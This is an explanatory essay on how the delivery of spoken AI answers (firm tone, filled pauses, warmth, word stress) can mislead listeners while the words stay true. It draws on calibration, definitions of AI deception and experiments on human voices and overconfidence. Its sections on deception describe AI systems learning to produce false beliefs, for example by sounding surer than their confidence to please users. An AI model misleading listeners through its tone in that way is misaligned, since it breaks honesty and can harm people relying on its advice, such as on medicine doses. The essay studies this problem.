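# Misleading listeners by tone of voice: confidence, hesitation, warmth and implied meaning in spoken AI

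## How a voice can mislead when every word is true

A spoken model is an AI system that answers aloud, whether it uses a single model to produce speech directly or several models in sequence. People use these systems through phone lines, apps and home speakers. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Listeners draw conclusions from how an answer is spoken as well as from its words. They use the manner of speaking to judge how sure the system is, whether it is still thinking, whether it cares about them and what it is hinting at. Those conclusions can be false even when the words are true. Few tests check for this. *Which Evaluation for Which Model?* (de Seyssel and Dhekane, 2025), a classification of tests for speech models, lists the melody and rhythm of speech among the areas with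 limited coverage.

### One answer, four deliveries

Suppose someone with a box of pills asks a spoken model how many to take. (The medicine and its numbers are invented.) The model answers, "On the leaflet, the dose is two tablets a day." The leaflet does give that dose, so the sentence is true, and its wording is neither pushy nor doubtful.

The model answers from memory and looks nothing up while it speaks. If someone asks it the same question ten times, it answers "two tablets" six times and "three tablets" four times. It has no information about any source that disagrees with the leaflet.

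If the model speaks the sentence firmly, at an even pace, with the pitch falling at the end, it sounds certain. The listener takes two tablets without reading the leaflet.

If the same sentence had an "um" after "leaflet", one listener might hear doubt, which is roughly accurate for a system that gives a different dose four times in ten. Another might think the system is checking something, which it isn't.

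A warm delivery, softer and slower, with a smile in the voice, suggests that the speaker wishes the listener well. Listeners can then easily assume that the speaker has considered their age and the other pills they take, when the model has no information about either.

Last, put the stress on one word: "On the *leaflet*, the dose is two tablets a day." The stress invites a contrast. Perhaps doctors allow more, and the leaflet is merely being careful. Linguists call something that a speaker conveys without saying it an implicature, and this one has nothing behind it. (Philosophers dispute whether misleading someone without a literal falsehood is any better than lying, a debate that Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, reviews.)

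These readings are plausible but have not been measured. A listener who has only heard this voice speak firmly may learn to ignore its firmness.

*Delivery* is everything in a spoken answer that a plain transcript leaves out: pitch, loudness, speed, pauses and emotional tone. Filled pauses such as "um" count as delivery here because ordinary transcripts drop them, although verbatim transcripts include them. A *paralinguistic cue* is a feature of delivery from which listeners infer something about the speaker, such as certainty, effort or feeling. De Seyssel and Dhekane use "paralinguistic" for how someone says something, and not for stable traits, such as accent, that reveal who is speaking. *Prosody* is the pattern of pitch, loudness and timing over a stretch of speech, so the stress on "leaflet" is prosodic. *Intonation*, a part of prosody, is the rise and fall of pitch within an utterance.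 It is distinct from average pitch, so a deep voice can still rise at the end of a sentence.

### Being right, being sure and sounding sure

The firm answer about the tablets was correct. Its only possible fault was a mismatch between how sure the model was and how sure it sounded. Describing that mismatch requires the idea of calibration.

A system is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt, writes this condition as $p(y = \hat{y} \mid \hat{p}) = \hat{p}$, where $\hat{y}$ is the system's answer, $y$ is the correct answer, and $\hat{p}$ is the system's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, about 45 in every 100 answers that the system holds with confidence 0.45 should be right.

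In the tablet example, six repetitions out of ten give a model confidence of 0.6. If the model answers 100 such questions about doses, each with confidence 0.6, and 60 of the answers are right, it is perfectly calibrated. But if it speaks all 100 answers in the same firm voice and listeners put its certainty at 0.9, they expect about 10 mistakes, but there are 40. They overestimate the model's certainty on every answer, including the 60 correct ones.

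Whether an answer is right, how sure the system is of it, and how sure it sounds are separate matters, and they can occur in any combination. A model may be 95% sure of an answer, sound 95% sure, and be wrong. That is an honest mistake, and it isn't made worse by the tone of voice. A model may also be 95% sure and right, but sound so hesitant that the listener rejects the answer.

Each of these quantities is hard to measure. Calibration can only be judged over many answers, because a single right or wrong answer can't show whether a confidence of 0.6 is accurate. Repeating a question measures only consistency, and a model can make the same mistake ten times out of ten. When Ulmer and colleagues examined how five commercial language models express confidence in text, they found calibration errors of up to 44%. How sure a speaker sounds is also hard to measure. Across the studies of human readers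 and speakers that they review, the word "possible" corresponds to probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Since even a word with a dictionary definition varies this much, researchers shouldn't guess what probability an "um" conveys and have to play it to people and ask.

### Where a spoken model gets its tone

Whether a firm tone could track the system's confidence at all depends on how engineers built the system.

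One design is a chain in which a speech recogniser turns the question into text, a language model writes the answer, and a speech synthesiser reads it out. Most deployed systems work this way, according to *DuplexCascade* (2026), a paper that proposes a faster version of the chain. The language model chooses the words, the synthesiser determines nearly all of the delivery, and only text passes between them. A language model's confidence of 0.6 in its answer is not passed on unless someone arranges for it, for instance by having the model write an "um" or a tag that requests a doubtful tone. Otherwise, a firm tone is the synthesiser's default setting and carries no information about the answer. Uberti and Malkani, two OpenAI engineers, note in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (2026) that chained systems also ignored cues such as tone and pacing in the user's speech.

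Another design uses one model that takes in sound, waits for the user to finish, and produces a spoken reply. Many of these models handle audio as tokens, short codes that the model predicts one after another, as a text model predicts pieces of words. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces how these codes changed. Early ones preserved the content of speech but lost the prosody. Newer schemes use several codes for each slice of sound. Mimi, for example, divides a second of audio into 12.5 slices with eight codes each. The first code carries roughly the content, and the other seven carry the remaining detail of the sound. A model that predicts all eight determines its delivery along with its words, so its internal uncertainty could affect its tone, which is impossible in a bare chain. This isn't guaranteed, however, because a model trained on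 recordings of assured narrators may sound assured about everything.

The newest design listens and speaks at once, which engineers call full-duplex. *D2* (2026), a paper on converting turn-taking models into full-duplex ones, treats a dialogue as a series of pairs $(X_i, Y_i)$, where $X_i$ is a stretch of the user's audio and $Y_i$ is the model's output for that stretch. In a turn-taking model each $X_i$ is a complete turn by the user, while in a full-duplex model it is a chunk that can be as short as 80 to 100 milliseconds, during which the model may speak or stay silent. With chunks that short, ten seconds of conversation contain 100 to 125 such choices. A pause in the middle of an answer, a "mhm" or a late start is therefore part of what the model generates, and a listener may take any of them as a sign of thought. In OpenAI's GPT‑Live, a full-duplex system, the model that speaks can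 also hand a hard question to a different model, so the voice and the answer may come from different models.

The boundaries between these designs are blurry. *DuplexCascade* makes a chain behave as full-duplex by splitting long turns into very short ones. In some single-model systems, such as Moshi, a stream of text runs slightly ahead of the sound and guides it, so the one network works somewhat like a chain. Lu and colleagues point out that products sold as full-duplex may make decisions about turns in a separate controller, in a small predictor that reads the language model's internal state, or in the token stream itself. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (2025), a test suite for such systems, associates single speech-to-speech models with tighter control of prosody, and chains with easier inspection. For any particular voice, one therefore has to find out which component set the pitch and timing,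 and whether that component had access to the system's confidence.

### Three definitions of deception

Researchers use "deceive" in at least three senses, and each gives a different answer about whether the four deliveries in the tablets example deceive anyone.

The traditional philosophical definition of deception requires intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a version in which to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. This doesn't require a false statement, or any statement. A person can deceive by wearing a wedding ring while unmarried, or by making a true remark in a fake accent, so a speaker can also deceive through tone of voice. Without the requirement of intention, the definition would include accidents. A white object that looks red under a coloured lamp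 would count as deceiving, as would a speaker who announces a talk on "Lewis", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, to a friend who thinks of C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers reserve "mislead" for the wider category of causing false beliefs, whether intentionally or not.

When the definition is applied to a spoken model, it is unclear whose intention counts. It is doubtful that the model has intentions, but its designers do. They deceived people if they chose a firm voice so that shaky answers would pass for solid ones, but not if they chose it because test users found it pleasant. A looser definition in the same encyclopedia entry requires only that the deceiver not believe the thing to be true. That would include designers who wanted listeners to trust the answers and never considered whether the answers deserved it. Similar rules are used in research on text chatbots. The labelling instructions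 in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) exclude replies that merely use confident language, unless there is also fabrication or deliberately misleading framing. If the same rules were applied to speech, the firm answer about the tablets would not count as deceptive.

A second approach defines deception by a learned tendency rather than by intention. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines it as systematically producing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. The system does not need literal beliefs or goals. It only has to behave this way regularly, in a pattern that makes sense as the result of optimising for something else, such as winning a game, pleasing users or imitating human text. Including imitation makes the definition broad enough to cover an "um" that a model picked up from recordings of people, if listeners regularly took the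 "um" as a sign of thought.

Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in a survey also titled *AI Deception*, give a narrower definition. They call a signal deceptive when the receiver's action brings the sender an actual or potential benefit, that action is reasonable given what the receiver now believes, and the belief differs from the sender's own. In the tablets example, the signal is the firm answer, the belief is "certainly two", and the action is skipping the leaflet. The benefit is harder to identify, but it would have to be something like a higher rating or continued use, which training or deployment decisions then reward. To tell such a pattern from a plain error, the survey proposes checking whether the signal becomes more likely as its benefit to the sender grows, whether it recurs in similar situations, and whether changing it changes what the receiver does.

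Under their third condition, the listener's belief need not be false, only different from the sender's. "Certainly two" can therefore be deceptive if the sender is unsure, even when two is the right dose. For deception that builds up over a long conversation, however, the same survey compares the listener's beliefs with reality. The two standards agree whenever the sender is right and sure of it, but they differ in the cases that matter for tone of voice.

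Other work on text distinguishes misleading output that serves a model's goal from misleading output that doesn't. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy, lists unstated uncertainty and selective evidence as behaviours that can occur without a goal, and gives a goal-directed counterpart for each. It also has a category for true statements that mislead through emphasis or implicature, which would include the stressed "leaflet". *JANUS* (2026) tests language models for the written equivalent, selecting and arranging true facts to favour a goal.

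Under the broadest approach, only the listener's belief matters. Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that a person who believes a robot cares about them has been deceived, even if no one intended it. One of their examples is a therapy in which carers give baby dolls to people with dementia. The makers designed the dolls as toys, but some patients believe the doll is a real baby and give up their bed to it. Critics such as Sorell and Draper reply that a robot seal can comfort someone without anyone intentionally making them believe it is a real seal, and so without deception. The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "deception". Sharkey and Sharkey think that whether a deception is wrong depends on its likely harm to individuals and society. An audience that knows how a show robot's trick works may enjoy it without being deceived.

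European consumer law has a related test. Under the chapter on *Unfair Commercial Practices*, a practice can mislead through its "overall presentation" even if the information in it is correct. The test is whether the practice, regardless of intention, deceives or is likely to deceive the average consumer and affects a decision about a transaction.

| Delivery | Intention | Learned tendency | Effect on the listener |
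|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Only if someone wanted listeners to overrate the answer | Yes, if training favoured a sure tone whatever the confidence, and listeners regularly overrate it | Yes, if the listener thinks the model surer than it is |
| With "um" | Only if someone put it there to suggest thought that is not happening | For Park and colleagues, yes if imitation produced it and listeners regularly hear thought; for Chen and colleagues, only if it also brings a benefit | Yes for a listener who hears checking; no for one who hears fair doubt |
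| Warm | Only if someone wanted to suggest care or attention that is absent | Yes, if training to please users produced it and false beliefs regularly follow | Yes for a listener who believes the model cares; no for one who just likes the sound |
| Stress on "leaflet" | Only if someone wanted the false hint | No for a stray stress; yes for a recurring pattern that serves some goal | Yes for a listener who picks up the hint |

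The difference is clearest with accidental stress, because a synthesiser can stress "leaflet" by accident and a listener can still take a third tablet as a result. The definitions also require different evidence. Recordings alone cannot establish intention, which requires documents or testimony from the people who made the voice, or some insight into the model. A learned tendency shows up in repeated trials and in the training history, though outsiders rarely see the training. Anyone who can run an experiment can test the effects on listeners.

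### A working definition

From here on, delivery misleads when, with the words held fixed, it moves the listener's belief away from what the system's own information supports.

This is an effect definition with two restrictions. Holding the words fixed means comparing recordings of the same sentence, a matched-transcript test, so that any difference in belief must come from the voice. "Moves" implies a starting point, and there is no speech without delivery to serve as one, so an experimenter has to choose a reference recording and admit that it is a choice. Suppose a plain reading of the sentence about the tablets leaves listeners thinking that the model is 0.7 sure, against its actual 0.6. The firm version takes them to 0.9 and misleads. The "um" takes them to 0.55, which is closer to the mark, so on certainty it does not mislead. It may still mislead the listener who now believes that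 the model is checking. A single recording can thus be faithful in one respect and misleading in another. (Turning such gaps into a score for a whole system takes more care.)

The other restriction is that delivery is judged against the system's information, not the facts. An honest mistake in a matching tone therefore does not count as misleading delivery, but a lucky guess in a firm tone does. The drawback is that a badly calibrated model will pass if it sounds exactly as sure as it is, even though people who rely on it will be harmed. The fault there lies in the model's confidence, and changing the voice would only hide it.

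The definition works less well for warmth. One can check whether a system has information about a listener's age or other medicines, but not, in the same way, whether it cares about the listener, and people disagree about what would settle that question. It is safer to test whether warm voices mislead listeners about things that can be checked, such as whether the advice took their own case into account.

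The definition also doesn't settle who is to blame. One company may supply the language model in a chain and another the synthesiser. In *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), OpenAI invites outside developers to shape an agent's tone, pace and style through written instructions, while a separate model can do the reasoning. A developer who asks for a reassuring tone on a pharmacy's phone line may never learn how uncertain the other model's answer about the tablets was. Sharkey and Sharkey treat responsibility as a separate question, which comes after whether a deception has occurred. An experiment can likewise show that a voice misled its listeners without showing whether its maker, the developer or anybody at all was at fault.

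## What makes a voice sound certain and honest: the Goupil experiments

The tablets example assumed that an even pace and a falling pitch make a speaker sound sure. Psychologists have tested this on human voices, most precisely in the four studies that Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021) report in *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*. Their 115 listeners heard recordings of human speech in which software had changed the delivery but not the word. No AI system spoke in any of the studies.

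Earlier researchers had mostly asked actors to speak confidently or doubtfully, measured the recordings, and checked whether listeners could tell the two apart. But an actor who tries to sound confident may also sound dominant, and listeners may be responding to the dominance. Pitch, loudness and speed also tend to change together when people talk, so researchers can't tell from a natural recording which of them listeners used.

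### Working backwards from choices

Goupil and colleagues used reverse correlation. The experimenter varies a sound or picture at random, asks people to make many choices, and infers from those choices what they were listening or looking for. The technique is also common in research on faces. Nölle, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic facial movements shape how confident speakers appear*, applied it to the brows and eyelids of animated speakers who answered "yes" or "no".

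For the voice study, a man and a woman recorded ten invented French-sounding words, such as "bazin" and "vizou". Software flattened the pitch of each recording, evened out the loudness and set the length to 480 milliseconds. It then drew random values for pitch, loudness and duration at five points in the word and filled in the values between those points. A typical pitch change was about a semitone up or down, and none exceeded 2.2 semitones. The team chose these ranges to match natural speech.

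Twenty native speakers of French each listened to 880 pairs of these altered words. Both words in a pair were the same invented word from the same speaker, so they differed only in the random changes. In one session, listeners picked the voice that sounded more certain. In another, a week apart, they heard the same pairs and picked the voice that seemed to be lying. Asking for a choice has an advantage over asking for ratings, because ratings also reflect how trusting or suspicious a listener is in general.

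The analysis is a subtraction. For each moment $t$ in the word,

$$k(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[x_i^{\text{sure}}(t) - x_i^{\text{unsure}}(t)\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, $x_i^{\text{sure}}(t)$ is the pitch at that moment in the version that the listener judged more certain, and $x_i^{\text{unsure}}(t)$ is the pitch in the other version. The curve $k(t)$ is the listener's profile for pitch. The team calculated similar profiles for loudness and duration, and for honesty as well as certainty. They then divided each profile by the sum of its absolute values, so that no single listener with an extreme profile would dominate the average.

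Suppose a listener judges certainty only by the pitch at the end of a word. In the middle of the word, the preferred versions are high in pitch as often as they are low, so the differences cancel and $k(t)$ stays near zero. At the end, the preferred versions are lower on average, say by a fifth of a semitone (an invented figure), so $k(t)$ dips. A listener with no idea what certainty sounds like would produce a flat line. Listeners don't have to explain their choices, and the experimenters don't have to guess in advance which features matter.

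### The profile of a sure voice

Listeners heard a voice as more certain when its pitch fell, when it was louder at the start of the word, and when it was faster. Steadier pitch and speed also made it sound more certain. The effect of pitch on certainty was clearest at the end of the word, in the last two of the twelve segments the team measured.

Average pitch made no detectable difference, so a low voice sounded no surer than a high one whose pitch moved in the same way. Average loudness didn't matter either, but where in the word the loudness fell did. These results contradict some of the work with actors, as well as what people believe. When Goupil and colleagues later asked 40 other French listeners to describe how people sound when they are sure and when they are lying, they tended to say that sure speakers have lower voices and liars have higher ones. They had no consensus about rising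 or falling pitch, which had influenced the first group's choices. If a company asks its users which qualities of a voice make them trust it, they may therefore answer sincerely but leave out the qualities that matter.

The honesty profiles looked much like the certainty profiles. In 61.4% of pairs, the voice a listener called more certain in one session was also the one they did not accuse of lying in the other. Chance would give 50%. Agreement was less than ten percentage points higher when listeners judged the same pair twice on the same question. Each session repeated a tenth of the pairs without warning, and listeners made the same choice only 69.9% of the time for certainty and 66.3% for honesty.

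Goupil and colleagues conclude that judgments of certainty and honesty rest on a common prosodic signature. It is safer to call the two sets of profiles similar than identical, because the conclusion depends partly on finding no significant difference between them. With 19 people left in the analysis (one missed the second session), the researchers could easily have failed to detect a moderate difference. The effect of speed on judgments of honesty also fell just short of the usual threshold for significance.

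### What changes when the speaker may be bluffing

In the second study, the team replaced the random values with the average profiles they had recovered. They made certain, honest, doubtful and lying versions of 16 recordings, each at three strengths, and 40 new French listeners rated them from 1 to 7. All the listeners heard the same sounds. The team told twenty of them that the speakers had been answering in a task that was sometimes hard and sometimes easy, and asked them to rate how certain each speaker was. They told the other twenty that the speakers had been playing a deceitful game of poker, and asked them to rate whether each speaker was lying.

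In the first group, 17 of the 20 listeners rated the certain and honest versions as clearly more certain than the others. The remaining three showed no clear preference. Stronger versions of a profile had stronger effects.

Of the 20 people who judged the poker players, eight took speakers who sounded doubtful for liars, seven took speakers who sounded sure for liars, and five did neither consistently. Presumably the seven expected a bluffer to put on a firm voice. Tone seemed to have only a weak effect on the group as a whole, largely because individuals responded in opposite directions. Women were less likely than men to take doubtful-sounding speakers for liars, but with only nine women and eleven men, this is no more than a hint.

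A person who asks a spoken model for a dose probably resembles the first group, because they assume the system is trying to give the right answer. Someone who suspects a sales pitch might resemble the second, and a firm tone could make them warier. If an experiment on a spoken model reports only the average effect on trust, it could show no effect even if the tone made many listeners more trusting and many others less so.

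### Other languages, and memory for words

If people learn these cues as a convention of French, listeners who don't know French should miss them. In the third study, 22 native speakers of English and 21 of Spanish, none of whom had been exposed to French, did the certainty task and rated the voices much as the French listeners had. Twelve people with other first languages, including Japanese, Mandarin and Marathi, gave similar ratings. Most of the participants spoke European languages, however, and one or two speakers of Mandarin or Japanese can't represent their languages. Goupil and colleagues say that tonal languages, where pitch distinguishes one word from another, are an important gap, as are dialects in which ordinary statements often end with rising pitch. The listeners in this study judged only certainty, so whether the honesty cues work across languages remains untested.

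The fourth study tested whether people notice the profile when they have no reason to. The 40 French listeners from the second study did this task first, before anyone had mentioned tone of voice. They heard six invented words in a row, then chose which of three written words they had heard. They recognised words spoken in a doubtful or lying tone slightly better, and about a twentieth of a second faster, than words spoken in a sure or honest tone. Their sensitivity scores, on which 0 means guessing, were 1.80 and 1.68 respectively. The difference is small, but it suggests that a doubtful tone attracts attention automatically and that a sure tone attracts less. This may be why a sure tone can pass without scrutiny, although the memory test did not measure whether listeners believed anything.

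All four studies used single invented words from two speakers, whereas a real answer is a meaningful sentence. Pon-Barry (2008), in *Prosodic manifestations of confidence and uncertainty in spoken language*, found signs of doubt in the words around the doubtful one as well as on the word itself, so a half-second profile misses some of them. The results also show only the direction in which a falling pitch shifts belief, not whether a listener who hears it thinks the speaker is 70% or 90% sure. This is because a forced choice shows only which of two voices sounds surer, and the team standardised each listener's ratings in the later studies. This second limit matters more for the previous section's definition of misleading delivery.

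### What a speaker's certainty does to the voice

Listeners could agree on how certainty sounds and still be wrong. To test whether speakers do sound that way when they are certain, Goupil and Aucouturier (2021), in *Distinct signatures of subjective confidence and objective accuracy in speech prosody*, recorded the same 40 people in a separate task. Each person worked alone, so that they had no one to impress.

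An invented word flashed on a screen for 16 milliseconds, and 16 to 116 milliseconds later a pattern covered the spot. The shorter the gap, the harder the word was to read. The participant then saw two candidates, such as "bazin" and "bizan", said aloud which one had appeared, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. After discarding recordings that a coder couldn't identify, the researchers had 9,033 spoken answers, each with a record of how visible the word had been, whether the answer was right, and how sure the speaker felt.

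Confidence and correctness usually go together, so the researchers used regressions to separate them. Correct answers were a little louder, and once the analysis took correctness into account, confidence had no detectable relation to loudness. Pitch at the end of the word was related to confidence, and correctness explained nothing further. Earlier in the word, pitch was related to both. Even among answers in which speakers reported the same general level of confidence, pitch in the middle of the word was higher when the answer was right, so the voice contained some information about accuracy that the speakers' ratings did not capture.

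These traces are faint, and a single word from a stranger is weak evidence even for a machine built for the task. The researchers trained a classifier that gives each recording the label of the most similar recordings it has stored. It scored 56.3 at telling sure answers from unsure ones and 54.5 at telling right answers from wrong ones, where guessing scores about 50. Its best result was 60.2, for separating right from wrong among answers that speakers had given with full confidence.

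Most of these results match what listeners expect, but the result for duration does not. Speakers lower their pitch at the end of an answer when they are certain, and listeners hear that fall as a sign of certainty. Average pitch is unimportant for both speakers and listeners. However, confident answers in this task were longer, while listeners in the perception study heard faster speech as more certain. Goupil and Aucouturier suspect that the relation between speed and confidence depends on the task, as it does for reaction times. If they are right, relying on fast speech will sometimes lead listeners to trust the wrong answer.

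Newer work supports the split between loudness and pitch but again doesn't settle the role of speed. Wilschut, Sense and van Rijn (2026), in *Cognitive and metacognitive markers of memory retrieval performance in speech prosody*, had 40 people learn English translations of Lithuanian words and say them aloud from memory. Loudness was related to whether the recalled word was correct, while pitch and speed of articulation were related mainly to how sure the learner felt.

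Similar vocal cues appear in longer speech. In *Vocal cues to eyewitness accuracy are detected by listeners* (Gustafsson, Laukka and colleagues, 2025), 51 people watched a film of a staged crime and described it in Swedish. Among their 3,344 statements, the correct ones were faster and louder, with shorter pauses, but average pitch was again practically the same. The researchers then played a balanced selection of statements to 277 listeners in Sweden, the United States and India. All three groups judged which statements were correct better than chance, though the Americans and Indians knew no Swedish. Unlike people in ordinary conversation, however, the listeners had been told to pay attention to tone and that the witnesses were sincere.

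### What people trust, and what goes with lying

*Acoustic-Prosodic Indicators of Deception and Trust in Interview Dialogues* (Levitan, Maredia and Hirschberg, 2018), the largest of these comparisons, studied lies rather than honest mistakes, using a game between pairs of strangers, 340 people in all. Each player answered 24 questions about their own life and invented false answers to half of them. A partner hidden behind a curtain interviewed the player and recorded which answers they believed. Everyone spoke English, but some players were native speakers of American English and others of Mandarin.

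Since the researchers knew both which answers were false and which ones the interviewer believed, they could compare the sound of lies with the sound of distrusted speech:

| Vocal feature | In false answers | In answers that interviewers disbelieved |
|---|---|---|
| Highest pitch | Higher | Higher, but the evidence is weak |
| Greatest loudness | Higher | Higher |
| Average pitch and loudness | No clear difference | No clear difference |
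| Speed | No clear difference overall | Slower |

Interviewers were right to be suspicious of peaks in loudness. Their trust in fast talkers was mostly unfounded, because speed didn't separate true answers from false ones across the whole group. Native Mandarin speakers did slow down when they lied in English, perhaps because inventing an answer in a second language takes more work, but native English speakers did not.

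The interviewers identified lies and truths correctly 56.75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used several hundred measurements of the voice, together with the speaker's gender and native language, reached about 75%. The recordings evidently contained more information about lying than the interviewers used. The 75% figure may slightly overstate the classifier's accuracy, because the researchers divided the data by answer, so the same speaker could have appeared in both training and testing.

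Goupil's and Levitan's findings on loudness seem to conflict, but they are based on different measurements. Goupil and colleagues found that a short word sounded more honest when it started loudly, but greater loudness overall gave no advantage. In Levitan's game, Levitan and colleagues measured the loudest moment in an answer that might run for several sentences, and found that answers with louder peaks were more often false and less often believed. A sudden peak in such an answer could reflect strain or protest. Anyone who designs a voice on the rule that loud means honest would have to ask which kind of loudness the rule refers to.

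### Signs of effort, with and without the effort

Goupil and colleagues propose that mental effort makes a voice sound doubtful. Air pressure below the vocal folds drops as a person breathes out, so a relaxed utterance tends to start higher and louder and end lower and softer. Thinking hard disturbs this pattern by tensing the vocal folds, which makes pitch higher and more variable, and by making the movements of speech slower and less regular. Together, these changes closely resemble the voice that listeners call doubtful. Lying can also take mental effort, which would explain why listeners use similar cues to judge honesty.

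On this account, a doubtful voice is like a shiver. People shiver because they are cold, and others can infer this from the shiver, although it didn't evolve to communicate it. People can also shiver on purpose. The comparison is supported by two findings. Speakers produce the cues when they are alone, and listeners recognise them in a language they don't know.

Other explanations fit parts of the evidence. Wilschut and colleagues suggest that people articulate an answer more forcefully when they remember it well, so a quiet answer would reflect a weak memory rather than hard thinking. They attribute the pitch and speed cues to a second process, in which speakers signal their confidence more or less deliberately. Goupil and Aucouturier's speakers had no audience, which counts against deliberate signalling as the whole explanation, but habits formed over a lifetime of conversation could persist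 when people speak alone. No experiment described here shows whether the cues are automatic by-products or well-practised habits.

A human speaker's voice is loosely linked to their state of mind, as the classifier scores show, and a skilled bluffer can work against that link. Listeners still have reason to pay attention to tone, because most speakers, most of the time, need no effort to sound doubtful when they are in doubt and steady when they know the answer.

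A speech synthesiser has no breath or vocal folds to constrain it, so it can end a guess with the same falling pitch as a well-supported answer. The perception experiments already show that speakers need not feel sure or doubtful to sound it. The man and woman who recorded the meaningless word "bazin" had no opinion about it, and software later gave the same recording a sure or a doubtful tone. Only three of the 115 listeners remarked without prompting that the voices had been processed. *Processing of prosodic cues of uncertainty in autistic and non-autistic adults* reports that Bellinghausen and colleagues also conveyed uncertainty with fully synthesised speech. They generated answers with a simulated vocal tract, and 28 students heard more uncertainty as the researchers combined more cues, including rising intonation and hesitation.

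In a chain, the synthesiser receives only text, so nothing corresponds to a human speaker's effort. A model that generates speech directly might learn some of the loose connection between doubt and tone from recordings of people, but the experiments on human speakers can't show whether it does. They also don't establish that listeners treat an artificial voice as they treat a person's, which would need separate experiments.

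### The problem of the neutral voice

Evidence from human speakers suggests that making a synthesiser speak neutrally wouldn't ensure that only its words convey confidence. Xiaoming Jiang, then a researcher at McGill University in Montreal, and Marc Pell asked six actors and public speakers to record statements in a confident, a nearly confident, an unconfident and a neutral voice. Sixty native speakers of English rated how confident the recordings sounded.

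| Voice that the speaker intended | Average confidence rating |
|---|---|
| Unconfident | 2.3 |
| Nearly confident | 3.5 |
| Neutral | 4.0 |
| Confident | 4.5 |

Speakers who tried to express no particular degree of certainty still sounded fairly certain. Their neutral voice was about three quarters of the way from unconfident to confident, higher than the voice that speakers had meant to sound nearly confident.

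The effort account predicts this, because if doubt disturbs the ordinary pattern of speech, then speech without that disturbance will sound free of doubt. A synthesiser that reads every sentence fluently, at an even pace and with a fall at the end, will sound fairly sure of all of them, even though nobody chose a confident setting. Reading the answer about the tablets "neutrally" would probably overstate the model's confidence of 0.6. Someone would have to change the words or the tone deliberately to make the answer sound less sure.

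It is unclear how large the overstatement would be. Jiang's listeners could compare neutral voices with doubtful and confident ones, but someone who has used the same even-toned assistant for a year has no such range to draw on. The ratings also can't be converted into probabilities, for the same reason as in Goupil's studies.

Even a carefully chosen neutral voice would not be neutral for everyone. *To believe or not to believe* (Jiang, Gossack-Keenan and Pell, 2020) describes an earlier brain-imaging experiment in which 26 English-speaking Canadians judged how believable a speaker sounded. Neutral statements activated different brain regions from confident and doubtful ones, which the researchers interpret as meaning that listeners have to infer more when the voice gives no explicit sign of confidence or doubt. In the paper's own experiment, English Canadians heard confident and doubtful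 statements in their own accent and in a regional or foreign one, and both tone and accent influenced whether they believed the speaker. A company that offers one synthetic voice worldwide is therefore choosing an accent as well as a tone, and some customers will find the same sentence easier to believe than others do.

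## Why a confident manner is punished less than confident words: the Tenney experiments

Listeners use tone to judge how sure a speaker is, and sometimes the speaker turns out to be wrong. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, asked people to judge a confident and a cautious person before and after learning how each had performed. When the result was poor, people turned against the person who had said they were good, but mostly still preferred the person who had only acted confident. The exception was a confident manner that was clearly about a specific claim or task. Participants judged only human actors, so applying the results to machines requires an inference.

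### Two findings that conflicted

Earlier research disagreed about what happens to overconfident people once others find them out. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes two studies by Tenney and colleagues. In one, 48 students read a courtroom transcript and found a witness who was absolutely sure more credible than one who admitted doubt. But if the transcript showed the witness making a mistake about when a thief had left the victim's room, they found the sure witness less credible than the doubtful one. In the other, 103 people compared two witnesses who contradicted each other about a car accident. They favoured the confident witness until they learned that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, and then they favoured the cautious one.

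The original paper, *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), explains the reversal by saying that people infer how well calibrated a witness is. A confident mistake is evidence that the witness's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. From related experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that credibility ultimately depends on whether people were justified in their beliefs.

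In three studies published in 2013, however, Kennedy, Anderson and Moore found that people who acted confident gained status. Even after others saw objective information about how these people had performed, the overconfident ones had no less status than people who had judged themselves accurately.

Anderson and Moore then joined Tenney for the 2019 paper, so it comes from researchers on both sides of the conflict. They noticed that the witnesses had stated their confidence, while the people in the 2013 studies had mostly shown it through tone of voice and posture.

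### The same poor score, after words and after manner

Experiment 1A had 444 online participants. Each guessed emotions from photographs of faces, then chose one of two men as a partner for another round. The pair's average score in that round would determine the participant's chances in a $50 draw. Participants learned about the two candidates in one of two ways.

Some participants read a few background facts and a statement from each man. The confident man said that he had done better in the practice round than the vast majority of people, and the cautious man said that he had probably scored below average. Instead of reading these statements, other participants watched 30-second videos in which the men talked only about things like where they were from and how many siblings they had. The confident man stretched his arms across the chairs beside him, looked up at the interviewer and spoke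 in a confident voice. The cautious man leaned forward, looked down and spoke softly and timidly.

Participants rated both men and picked one. The researchers then told them that both men had scored below average in the practice round, and asked them to rate and pick again. Three other versions followed the same plan. One used a harder task, guessing people's ages, and gave both candidates a score of 2 out of 10. Experiment 1B used women as candidates. In Experiment 2, the students who judged manner met the two men in person and questioned each for a minute. All the students later learned that both men had scored about average.

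| Version | Participants | Chose the candidate with confident words, before and after the scores | Chose the candidate with a confident manner, before and after the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: men | 444 | 68%, then 40% | 69%, then 67% |
| Repeat with age-guessing | 201 | 59%, then 36% | 69%, then 66% |
| 1B: women | 311 | 69%, then 38% | 71%, then 66% |
| 2: men, in person | 256 | 60%, then 37% | 66%, then 65% |

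Before participants learned the candidates' scores, confident words and a confident manner helped a candidate about equally. Afterward, most participants who had read the boast preferred the cautious candidate, while about two thirds of those who had seen the confident manner still preferred the confident one.

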